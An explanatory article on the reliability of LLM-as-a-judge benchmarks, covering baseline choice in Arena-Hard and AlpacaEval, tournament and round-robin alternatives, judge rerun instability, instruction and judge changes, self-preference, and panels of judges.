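Don-Yehiya and colleagues published a larger experiment in March 2026. They used Arena-Hard v2.0 and 22 models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Five open models served as judges and made 866,250 comparisons. For each baseline, they calculated the Kendall correlation of its ranking with the ranking the same judge produced by comparing all pairs of models, and with the Chatbot Arena ranking of September 2025.

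With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Gemma 3 27B was the best baseline for reproducing the all-pairs ranking, with a correlation of 0.957. The worst was o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with 0.818. Of the 231 pairs of models, about 5 were in a different order from the all-pairs ranking with Gemma as the baseline, and about 21 with o3. The correlation was generally highest for baselines from the middle of the ranking and fell towards both ends. Correlation with the human ranking was much lower for every baseline, from 0.324 with o3 (about 34% of pairs in the opposite order) to 0.581 with Qwen3 32B (about 21%).

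| Judge | All-pairs ranking: best baseline | All-pairs ranking: o3 | Human ranking: best baseline | Human ranking: average baseline | Human ranking: o3 | Human ranking: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.581 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.590 | 0.510 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.505 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
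| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.495 | 0.413 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.419 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

For all five judges, o3 was the worst baseline on both measures. The results for weak baselines were less consistent. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked low and was the second-worst baseline, at 0.827. With GPT-OSS 120B as judge, it reached 0.922, well above the average of 0.884, although it may also have ranked higher with that judge. When the researchers repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 older models, the worst baseline was a weak model from 2023, Falcon 40B, with a correlation of 0.600. The correlation was 0.964 for Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B, and 0.891 and 0.782 for two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, which AlpacaEval uses as its baseline.

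An earlier experiment had pointed to the problem with strong baselines. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used each of 18 models in turn as the baseline, with the prompts of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With most of the strong judges, the higher a baseline ranked in Chatbot Arena, the less the resulting ranking agreed with Arena's. They had picked models that ranked highly at the time, which may be why they found that agreement declined steadily, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it peaked with mid-ranked baselines.

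A baseline that reproduces the all-pairs ranking well doesn't necessarily agree well with people. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Qwen3 235B was the third-worst baseline for reproducing the all-pairs ranking (0.844) and the second-best for agreement with the human ranking (0.571). The all-pairs ranking comes from the same judge, so it includes that judge's preferences for length or style, and a baseline can reproduce those too. Correlation with the all-pairs ranking measures only what is lost by comparing fewer pairs. The best human correlations in the table are also partly due to luck, since they are the highest of 22 attempts.

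### Why the strongest model made the worst baseline

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, which left only about 250 that could affect the candidates' order. With a baseline from the middle, such as Gemma 3 27B, the number of models that beat it varied much more evenly from prompt to prompt.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average share of informative prompts was lowest with o3 as the baseline (45.5%) and highest with o3-mini (61.1%). The o3 figure overstates how informative o3 is as a baseline, because it counts a slight loss and a strong loss as different verdicts, while the win rates behind the rankings treated both as losses.

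Baselines with a larger share of informative prompts generally reproduced the all-pairs ranking better, and that share accounted for 59% of the variation in the correlation. However, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B had almost the same share, 57.8% and 57.6%, but correlations of 0.957 and 0.844, respectively. Part of the remaining difference may be chance, and part may arise because the baseline affects how much each topic counts.

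Adding prompts improved the rankings produced with most baselines, but o3 remained a poor baseline. The researchers drew random samples of 50 to 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with the human one. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average baseline's agreement with the human ranking rose with the number of prompts and nearly matched that of the all-pairs ranking at about 600. The all-pairs ranking's agreement became more stable with more prompts but hardly improved on average. Agreement with o3 as the baseline remained far below both, even on the full benchmark.

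### Does the baseline matter as much as the judge?

Benchmark designers usually take more care over the judge than over the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much each affects agreement with the human ranking. When the judges compared all pairs, the correlation with that ranking ranged from 0.333 for Qwen3 8B to 0.514 for GPT-OSS 120B, a difference of 0.181, which the paper's text misprints as 1.81. The text gives the difference between the best and worst baselines as 0.181 to 0.305, depending on the judge, while the paper's detailed tables give a slightly different range of 0.162 to 0.295.

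The researchers conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge, and often more. Comparing the gaps between best and worst somewhat overstates the baseline's effect, because such gaps tend to grow with the number of options, and there were 22 baselines but only five judges. Standard deviations give a fairer comparison. The standard deviation of the human correlation was between 0.042 and 0.066 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across the five judges. A designer who picked both at random would therefore face similar risks from each, with the judge mattering slightly more. But designers tend to choose a well-known strong model as the baseline, which was the worst option here.

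### Comparing more pairs

One response is to stop relying on a single baseline. Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the results, so that each model's score reflects many opponents. Because a full round-robin is expensive, they also designed a cheaper version called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking, or SWIM. It borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The steps are:

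1. Pick a model at random to start the list of ranked models.
2. Pick a newcomer at random and compare it with a random model from the list on every prompt.
3. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all results so far, which gives a first estimate of the newcomer's strength.
4. Among the listed models that the newcomer has not yet met, find the one closest to it in strength. Compare the two on every prompt and update the estimates.
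5. Repeat step 4 until the newcomer's number of opponents reaches the base-2 logarithm of the list's length, rounded up. Add the newcomer to the list and return to step 2.

With SWIM, a model added to a list of 19 is compared with five of them instead of all 19. Ranking 20 models from scratch takes 65 pairings, compared with 190 for a round-robin and 19 for a single baseline. The first opponent may be much stronger or weaker than the new model, but later ones are close to its level, where a prompt is most likely to show a difference between the two. In 2,000 trials with randomly selected models, SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost exactly as well as the round-robin did. The researchers made this comparison only without controlling for response length.

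*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) replaces the baseline with a knockout tournament on every prompt. The program pairs the models at random, the judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the winners go through to the next round until one model is left. Each prompt gets a new draw, and a Bradley–Terry model combines the results. Nineteen models play 18 matches on each prompt, one fewer than with a separate baseline. Strong models play up to five matches and many weak ones only one, so the method uses more of its matches to compare models at the top of the leaderboard.

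On 500 Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, the tournament's Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.970, compared with 0.964 for the usual baseline method. That gain is too small to matter much, and with 250 prompts the baseline method was slightly ahead. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the correlations were 0.933 for the tournament and 0.912 for the baseline method. The advantage was larger with the small judge Qwen2.5-7B (0.811 compared with 0.756), but the tournament did worse than the baseline method with two even smaller judges. The tournament won by a wider margin in a simulation where the Bradley–Terry model held, which rules out cycles. Tournaments can therefore have an advantage without cycles, because they waste fewer comparisons on uninformative prompts. The simulated baseline was a strong model, GPT-4 Turbo, so a better choice of baseline might have narrowed the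 gap.

A designer can also use several fixed baselines, as WildBench does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with one random baseline, added others one at a time, and averaged the results over 40 random orders. A single random baseline had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking. Adding baselines raised this towards 1, which it must reach when all 22 models serve as baselines. Extra baselines can therefore improve on a random one by at most 0.08 on average, less than the 0.10 gained by using a random baseline instead of o3. Replacing a bad baseline before the benchmark starts requires no extra judgements, whereas each additional baseline requires another full set.

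The next table adds these designs to the earlier cost comparison for 22 models on 750 prompts, with one judgement per pair of answers.

| Design | Judgements for 22 models | Extra judgements for a 23rd model |
|---|---|---|
| One of the models as baseline | 15,750 | 750 |
| Knockout on each prompt | 15,750 | 750, against the top model only |
| Three of the models as baselines | 45,000 | 2,250 |
| SWIM | 56,250 | 3,750 |
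| Round-robin | 173,250 | 16,500 |

The knockout's last entry reflects Son and colleagues' suggestion to add a new model by comparing it with the top model. They found this more reliable than placing it by a kind of binary search. A leaderboard that grew this way would again depend on a fixed, very strong opponent.

Other researchers choose adaptively which models to compare. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) first finds a new model's rough position in the ranking and then refines it. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* picks the pairs expected to give the most precise estimates of the models' abilities.

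### Is it worth giving up the fixed baseline?

Xu and colleagues argue that benchmarks should drop the fixed baseline because it produces unreliable rankings. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also advise against a single baseline when a practical alternative exists, but they expect leaderboards to keep using one and want designers to choose it better. Which advice is better for a leaderboard depends on how much a round-robin improves the ranking.

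In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the round-robin raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% when both methods used length control. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and the Kendall correlations imply how many of these each method ordered differently from the human ranking.

| Method | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
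| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

Length control corrected 18 pairs with only a regression, while the round-robin corrected four or five and needed ten times as many pairings as a single baseline. Yi-34B ranked 17th in the human votes but 7th on AlpacaEval, and the round-robin moved it only to 8th. Length control put it 14th with either a single baseline or the round-robin. A judge that prefers long answers will prefer them against every opponent, so adding opponents doesn't remove the preference. The human ranking in this study was adjusted for style, which probably made length control look more effective than it would have against the raw votes.

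Even the four corrected pairs may not all be due to the additional opponents. The researchers compared AlpacaEval's published leaderboard with their own round-robin, in which the judge saw each pair of answers four times, and the extra judgements alone would have reduced noise. AlpacaEval's baseline was also one of the strongest models in the set, ranking third by raw win rate. A mid-ranked baseline might have achieved part of the gain without any extra judgements, but the paper doesn't report how well results from the other 19 baselines correlate with human judgements.

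In the newer experiment's table of five judges, the all-pairs ranking agreed with the human ranking barely more than the average single-baseline ranking did. Its largest advantage was 0.015, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, and with Qwen3 8B the average baseline was slightly ahead. Comparing all pairs took eleven times as many judgements but hardly improved agreement with people. Avoiding o3 as the baseline improved it a lot.

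Gao and colleagues found much the same with strong judges. They ranked 18 models using comparisons between all pairs, then using only the comparisons with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. On Arena-Hard's prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.938 for all pairs and 0.928 for the single baseline. With GPT-4o as the judge, it was 0.944 for all pairs and 0.953 for the single baseline. The correlation often fell more with weaker judges, and with GPT-4o mini it dropped from 0.810 to 0.715. More comparisons can average out a noisy judge's errors, but the results for Qwen3 8B show that they don't always bring the ranking closer to people's.

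Those results come from designs with very different budgets. Gao and colleagues also fixed the total number of judgements and varied how many pairs the judge compared on each prompt. Agreement with the human ranking was better when they used more prompts and fewer comparisons per prompt. For a long leaderboard with a capable judge, the evidence therefore favours using a well-chosen baseline and spending any spare money on more prompts first. The case for direct comparison is stronger when choosing between two close competitors, because their win rates against a third model can mislead and comparing them directly costs no more than adding one model to the leaderboard.

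### Choosing a baseline

Many studies that use a fixed baseline don't need a full ranking, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend starting from the question the study has to answer. If a team wants to know whether a new training method improves on an existing one, it should compare the two resulting models directly. One of them can serve as the baseline, and the result doesn't depend on transitivity unless the team draws conclusions about other pairs. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three judgements per prompt, the same as comparing each with an outside baseline. With four or more, a team may need only a few pairs, such as a new method against the standard one and a cheaper version against the new method.

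For a full ranking, the researchers advise using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as baselines, then testing the remaining candidates on a small sample. They tried this with ten random prompts and between 3 and 22 models, estimating the informative share for all 22 possible baselines. Even with only a few models, the estimates correlated at more than 0.86 with the shares on the full benchmark, and the worst baselines always ranked near the bottom. With three models, such a pilot takes at most 22 × 3 × 10 = 660 judgements, about 4% of a full run. It is better at excluding bad baselines than at finding the best one, because the good ones have very similar shares. The researchers also want benchmarks to publish the informative share next to the scores, so that readers can see how much of the test separated the models.

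By this standard, o3-mini, the Arena-Hard v2.0 baseline for coding and mathematics, was a good choice for the models of early 2025. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, it had the highest informative share of all 22 models, and the ranking it produced had a correlation of 0.948 with the all-pairs ranking. But a baseline is in the middle only relative to the models being compared. As stronger models arrive, they beat an old baseline on more and more prompts, until it separates them as poorly as a very weak model would. The designers then have to pick a stronger baseline, and they can't compare old scores with new ones unless they rerun the judge on every model they want to keep.

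## Experiments that change or rerun the judge

Scores from a rerun are useful only if the judge would give roughly the same verdicts again. To make this more likely, researchers usually fix the exact version of the judge model and set its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt and answers should produce the same verdict every time.

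Judges that run on a provider's servers often don't give exactly the same verdicts when rerun on the same inputs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* lists likely causes but does not test them. A server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can affect how it rounds numbers in its calculations. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes. Every later token depends on that choice, so two runs can reach different verdicts.

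### The same judge, run three times

Yorke measured the effect in October 2026 on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, using the same answers throughout from GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate and o3-mini as the baseline. GPT-4.1 judged every pair in both orders, with Arena-Hard's instructions, a fixed model version and a temperature of zero. Yorke gave the five labels values from −2 to 2 and averaged the values from the two orders for each prompt. A positive average counted as a win for the candidate, zero as a tie and a negative one as a loss.

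Three runs on the same day gave similar scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. But two runs disagreed about the outcome on an average of 21.2% of the prompts, a share called the test–retest disagreement.

The score moved so little because most of the changes cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's. Most changes were to or from a tie, and the winner reversed on only 2.0% of prompts. Some changes came from the rule for combining the two orders, which counts a tie in one order and a slight win in the other as a win. When Yorke counted these cases as ties, the disagreement fell only to 19.3%.

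The changes were concentrated on prompts where the judge had little or no preference between the two answers. Yorke used one run to measure how strongly the judge preferred either answer, and the other runs to count changes. The outcome changed on 43% of the prompts that had been exact ties, but on about 5% of those with an average preference of at least 1.5 in either direction.

A one-point difference can change a model's rank when other models have similar scores. Yorke scored the three runs by Arena-Hard's method and compared them with the benchmark's published judgements of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28. Its rank varied this much because several models scored within about two points of it.

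### Why another study found smaller changes

*Pinned and Still Unstable*, published a month earlier, found much lower rates. Four judges compared ten candidates' answers with the baseline's, ten times each, on the first version of Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same pair of answers. The AlpacaEval run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never completed.

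| Judge | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The studies used different judges, and several design differences also tend to make the rate higher in Yorke's. She chose two models with published scores close to 50%, so many prompts were close calls. The Arena-Hard baseline in the other study was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, more than a year and a half older than any of the candidates. Yorke's outcomes also combine two verdicts, whereas the other study showed the judge each pair once, always with the baseline's answer first. If a single verdict has a 10% chance of changing, the chance that at least one of two independent verdicts changes is 19%, although not every such change alters the outcome.

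A pilot in the same study supports the idea that the design affects how often verdicts change. Haiku changed 2.9% of its verdicts between runs when it compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 prompts and wrote its verdicts as ordinary text. That is about 20 times its rate in the main experiment, where it compared candidates with the old GPT-4 and had to return verdicts in a fixed format.

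Yorke suspects that output format may be the most important difference, because her rates fell to between 2.0% and 7.0% when the judge returned only a label. That can't fully account for the difference, since the judges in the other study also wrote an explanation before the verdict. But Arena-Hard's instructions make the judge solve the problem first, and a longer text gives two runs more chances to diverge.

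Both studies used a temperature of zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that an average of 13.6% of verdicts changed at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the judge's output more random. Combining several runs made the verdicts more stable, but an estimated 15 or more runs are needed for 90% reliability on the 28% of questions with the least stable verdicts.

### How much reruns affect a ranking

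In all ten runs of *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge put the same three models in the top three and the same five in the top five. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were almost tied, swapped places in four of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a less stable judge, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Haiku was nearly deterministic, but its top five still differed in at least 36% of pairs because two candidates were almost tied for fifth place.

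The study also compared this instability with the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. It repeatedly resampled the prompts, drew one of the ten runs for each, and checked whether each model still scored higher than the one directly below it. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard kept their order in fewer than 95% of the samples. The number was still six when the judge's ten runs were averaged to remove its instability. Repeating the judgements would therefore do little to separate neighbours on this leaderboard, but adding prompts would help.

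### A repeatable judge can still be biased

An LLM judge can be consistent across repeated runs and still be influenced by the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found this in *Reliability without Validity*, a study of 21 judges. They measured repeatability on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges whose repeatability they measured, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and changed its verdict on 12.2% of pairs.

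GPT-4.1, the judge in Yorke's experiment, scored 0.955 on MT-Bench and 0.891 on JudgeBench, a set of harder problems where one answer is objectively correct. The average score also fell from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, which suggests that a judge's repeatability depends on the prompts. Norman and colleagues did not test AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, and they turned off or limited the judges' internal reasoning where possible. Their scores can't be converted into a figure comparable to Yorke's 21.2%.

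### Changing the judge's instructions

A change of instructions will appear to alter many verdicts if a simple rerun already does so. Yorke therefore ran GPT-4.1 under eight sets of instructions and repeated each one. The sets combined three choices:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy ahead of helpfulness.
- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the label.
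- The instructions either said nothing about the type of task or described it as coding assistance.

For each set, Yorke calculated how many more outcomes changed than reruns would explain:

excess = outcomes that differ from the default − average of the two setups' test–retest disagreements

In the label-only setup, 41.6% of outcomes differed from those in the default setup. Test–retest disagreement was 21.2% for the default and 5.6% for label-only, an average of 13.4%. Subtracting that average from 41.6% leaves an excess of 28.2 percentage points. The expected excess would be zero if both setups gave every prompt the same chances of a win, tie and loss.

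| Criteria | Output | Coding description | Change in score | Outcomes changed | Test–retest disagreement | Excess (points) | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (default) | Reasoning | No | – | – | 21.2% | – | 18.5% |
| Arena-Hard | Reasoning | Yes | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning | No | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 | 21.1% |
| Accuracy first | Reasoning | Yes | −0.35 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 | 19.3% |
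| Arena-Hard | Label only | No | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 | 43.5% |
| Arena-Hard | Label only | Yes | −3.52 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 | 41.0% |
| Accuracy first | Label only | No | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 | 52.7% |
| Accuracy first | Label only | Yes | −3.71 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 | 50.6% |

Asking the judge for only the label had by far the largest effect. Under Arena-Hard's criteria, 31.4% of outcomes changed from a win or loss to a tie, 6.2% changed from a tie to a win or loss, and 4.0% changed winner. The candidate's score fell from 53.5 to 49.4, so it lost its small lead. This version also dropped the instructions to solve the problem first and to correct errors, so the missing explanation may not be the cause. A judge that hasn't worked out the solution may have less basis for preferring either answer.

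The label-only setups were also the most repeatable, but that doesn't make them more accurate, because a judge can reach the same verdict each time if it always misses the same error.

Putting accuracy first barely moved the score but changed more outcomes than reruns would explain. The coding description had a smaller effect. It was false for the mathematics prompts, and there the excess over the changes expected from reruns was clearer than on the coding prompts, where the description was true and the excess could have been chance. Across all 17 runs of the eight setups, only 131 of 496 prompts (26.4%) had the same outcome every time.

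There was usually no answer key to show which setup was right, but one programming problem came with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both programs on them. The candidate's program failed all three and the baseline's passed them all. In May, the default judge gave the failing program a decisive win. A repeat in August reversed the verdict, and the judge also favoured the working program when given the accuracy-first instructions. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it shows that rerunning the judge can change whether a wrong answer wins.

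Judges are much more consistent when they have the correct answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models 600 exam questions with the correct answers and asked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were right. They varied the length of the instructions and the amount of reasoning, which made 60 setups in all. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and never fell below 92.7%. These figures may be slightly too high, because they counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the setups agreed on it, and settled only the remaining 47 items by hand.

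The instructions still affected the kind of error. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of the judges' errors with short instructions and 52% with long ones. On the 47 disputed items, replacing the judge model changed 36.5% of the verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not rerun any setup unchanged, so some of those verdicts may have changed even with the same judge model.

### Replacing the judge model

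In May 2026, Yorke also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same answers under Arena-Hard's default instructions. With Gemini, the score changed by 0.18 points, but 38.3% of outcomes differed from GPT-4.1's. With Claude, the score fell by 3.97 points and 35.0% of outcomes differed. Repeating the GPT-4.1 run in August changed 20.0% of outcomes.

These comparisons are weaker than the October ones. Yorke ran Claude and Gemini only once each, so it is unknown how often either would disagree with itself on a rerun. The GPT-4.1 runs did not use a fixed version, so the model may have changed between May and August. Gemini ran with its internal reasoning switched off, and Claude ran with a shorter maximum response length. The results therefore compare complete judging setups, including their software and settings.

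With ten candidates, *Pinned and Still Unstable* could compare whole rankings. On AlpacaEval, the Kendall correlations between the judges' rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. They were lower on Arena-Hard:

| Judges compared on Arena-Hard | Kendall correlation | Pairs in opposite order, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 5 |
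| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 13 |

Even switching to a newer version of the same model reordered five pairs, which matters when a provider retires a judge and the benchmark has to use its successor. Some of the disagreement on Arena-Hard may arise because a length limit cut off some of the candidates' longer answers, and judges may differ in how they treat incomplete answers.

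The study also tested 15 expectations about which of two models should score higher, based mostly on developers' product tiers and public leaderboards. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Rerunning a single judge can therefore make a result look more reliable than it is.

Absolute grades also varied by judge. On MT-Bench, the same answers averaged 9.58 out of ten with Gemini as the judge and 7.64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

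### When the judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than their quality deserves. A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, so measuring the bias requires an independent assessment of quality. Suppose a judge gives its own answers a 70% win rate against another model's, and reliable independent assessors give the same answers 60%. The ten-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

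*Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses this approach, with independent ratings from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It found that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training both influence the bias. But the three raters are also language models, so if they share the judge's preferences, those preferences will be wrongly counted as differences in quality.

In an early check in 2024, Dubois and colleagues, who designed AlpacaEval, used GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large (all now outdated) as judges in turn. All three put the models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus ranked GPT-4 Turbo above itself. This was good evidence that the choice of judge hadn't decided that particular ranking. It didn't rule out self-preference, because a judge can add several points to its own score without changing the order if the gaps between models are large.

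Later studies found that a judge's preference for its own answers can extend to those of other models in its family, meaning models from the same developer or series. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared judges from four families and found that, after a correction for measurement error, all four favoured their own family's answers. Much of this advantage was related to the probability the judge assigned to the text. A judge may therefore favour these answers because their wording is familiar, without identifying which model wrote them.

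Two other results could be examples of family preference, but both have other possible explanations. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked itself above Qwen3 235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges put Qwen first. The cut-off answers may have contributed to this result. In the exam experiment by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, at least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors consisted of accepting a wrong answer, and a Gemini model had written all the answers. Distinguishing family preference from general leniency would also require testing Gemini 3.7 Flash on wrong answers from other developers' models.

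### A baseline that is also the judge

GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge in AlpacaEval 2, so any self-preference lowers the candidates' scores. If self-preference gives the baseline the same advantage on every prompt, the effect in the Bradley–Terry model is the same as using a stronger baseline, and the candidates' order doesn't change.

A candidate related to the judge causes a more serious problem, because it gets an advantage its competitors lack. Suppose the judge's bias adds 0.4 to the strength of every model in its own family. If a related candidate has a true strength of 0 and an unrelated one has 0.3, the unrelated candidate should rank higher. The table shows their win rates against two baselines of strength 0.

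| Baseline | Related candidate (0) | Unrelated candidate (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge's family | 50% | 48% |
| From another family | 60% | 57% |

The weaker candidate ranks first in both cases. Choosing a baseline from another family raises both scores but doesn't correct the order, because the bias favours one of the candidates. Correcting the order requires a different judge or a reliable estimate of the bias.

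Yorke's experiment involved this kind of relationship, since OpenAI developed the judge, the candidate and the baseline, and GPT-4.1 mini is a smaller version of the judge, GPT-4.1. The candidate's score fell by four points with Claude as the judge, as one would expect if GPT-4.1 favoured GPT-4.1 mini. But the score hardly changed with Gemini as the judge, so the two replacements give no clear evidence of family preference.

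### Whether verdicts follow the stated criteria

A benchmark's instructions tell the judge what to value, but they don't guarantee that its verdicts depend on those qualities. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard's prompts with instructions of their own. Four judges compared the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings:

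overall = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style

Another version included squares and products of the ratings, in case the criteria combined in a more complicated way. If a fixed rule of this kind determined the verdict from the ratings, the unexplained share of the variation would be close to zero.

| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the ratings do not explain |
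|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 71–91% |

Failure to follow instructions doesn't explain all of this. The judge was instructed to decide how much each criterion should count for each task, which a regression with one set of weights for all prompts can't capture. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the program also recorded about 13 to 17% of the ratings in the settings without reasoning as ties because it could not read them. All four judges are small or old by now. The results are a good reason to distrust these judges' explanations of their own verdicts, but they don't establish how closely a current judge follows Arena-Hard's instructions.

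Feuer and colleagues also found that rankings of the models by different criteria were nearly identical, with most correlations above 0.93. They conclude that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. But one group of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Over such a wide range, even a perfect judge would rank the models similarly on most criteria. A stronger test would use answers that are correct but badly written, or well written but wrong.

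Changing the judge's criteria avoids some of these problems, because it shows whether the verdicts change in response. In Yorke's experiment, telling GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first produced an excess of 6.7 percentage points, so the criteria had some influence on its verdicts. Few of the verdicts could be checked, so it is unclear whether the new ones were more accurate.

### Panels of judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging or majority vote. *Replacing Judges with Juries* reported in 2024 that a panel of smaller models from different developers agreed with people better than a single large judge did, and cost less. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

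Recent evidence suggests that judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each item. The panel carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

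Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more such judges could not raise it above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

Repeated votes from the same model add even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, three votes are equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent when all judges had the same instructions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, but mixing families still didn't reduce the number of judges a benchmark needed. The judges in that study graded single answers, and the study with nine judges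 did not use chatbot answers, so the exact numbers may differ for AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.

Averaging can still remove tendencies that differ between judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models rate how positive or toxic sentences were, and compared the results with human ratings. Combining the ratings of three different models reduced the average deviation from the human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for positivity, which is possible because some models rated too high and others too low.

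A panel of judges from different model families is more likely to reduce self-preference than a shared bias toward long answers. If one judge in three gives its own family six extra points and the others give it none, the average advantage is two points. If all three give long answers six extra points, the average is still six. Every family represented on the panel also keeps some advantage, so candidates from other developers remain at a disadvantage.

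### What different uses can tolerate

Ranking models that are far apart is the safest use of these judges. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran each of the four judges ten times and found that no candidate's win rate crossed 50% between runs and that each judge's top model stayed the same. Rerunning a judge can change the order of neighbours on a leaderboard, and switching to a different judge can change it more. A developer who wants to claim a lead of one or two points should therefore repeat the judgements and try at least one judge from another family. They would also need more prompts.

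Verdicts on single prompts are far less reliable. Developers sometimes rerun a benchmark after updating a model to find prompts on which the new version does worse. In Yorke's first two runs, 49 prompts moved towards the baseline although neither model's answers had changed. A developer comparing those runs would have found 49 apparent setbacks, all caused by the judge.

The same instability affects verdicts that serve as training data. Yorke found three prompts on which both answers passed every check she applied, yet each model won under at least one setup. She suggests that forcing a preference between two correct answers may teach a model to imitate a style of presentation, but she didn't test this. She also didn't test majority votes over repeated runs, which might make the labels more stable but wouldn't guarantee that they are correct.

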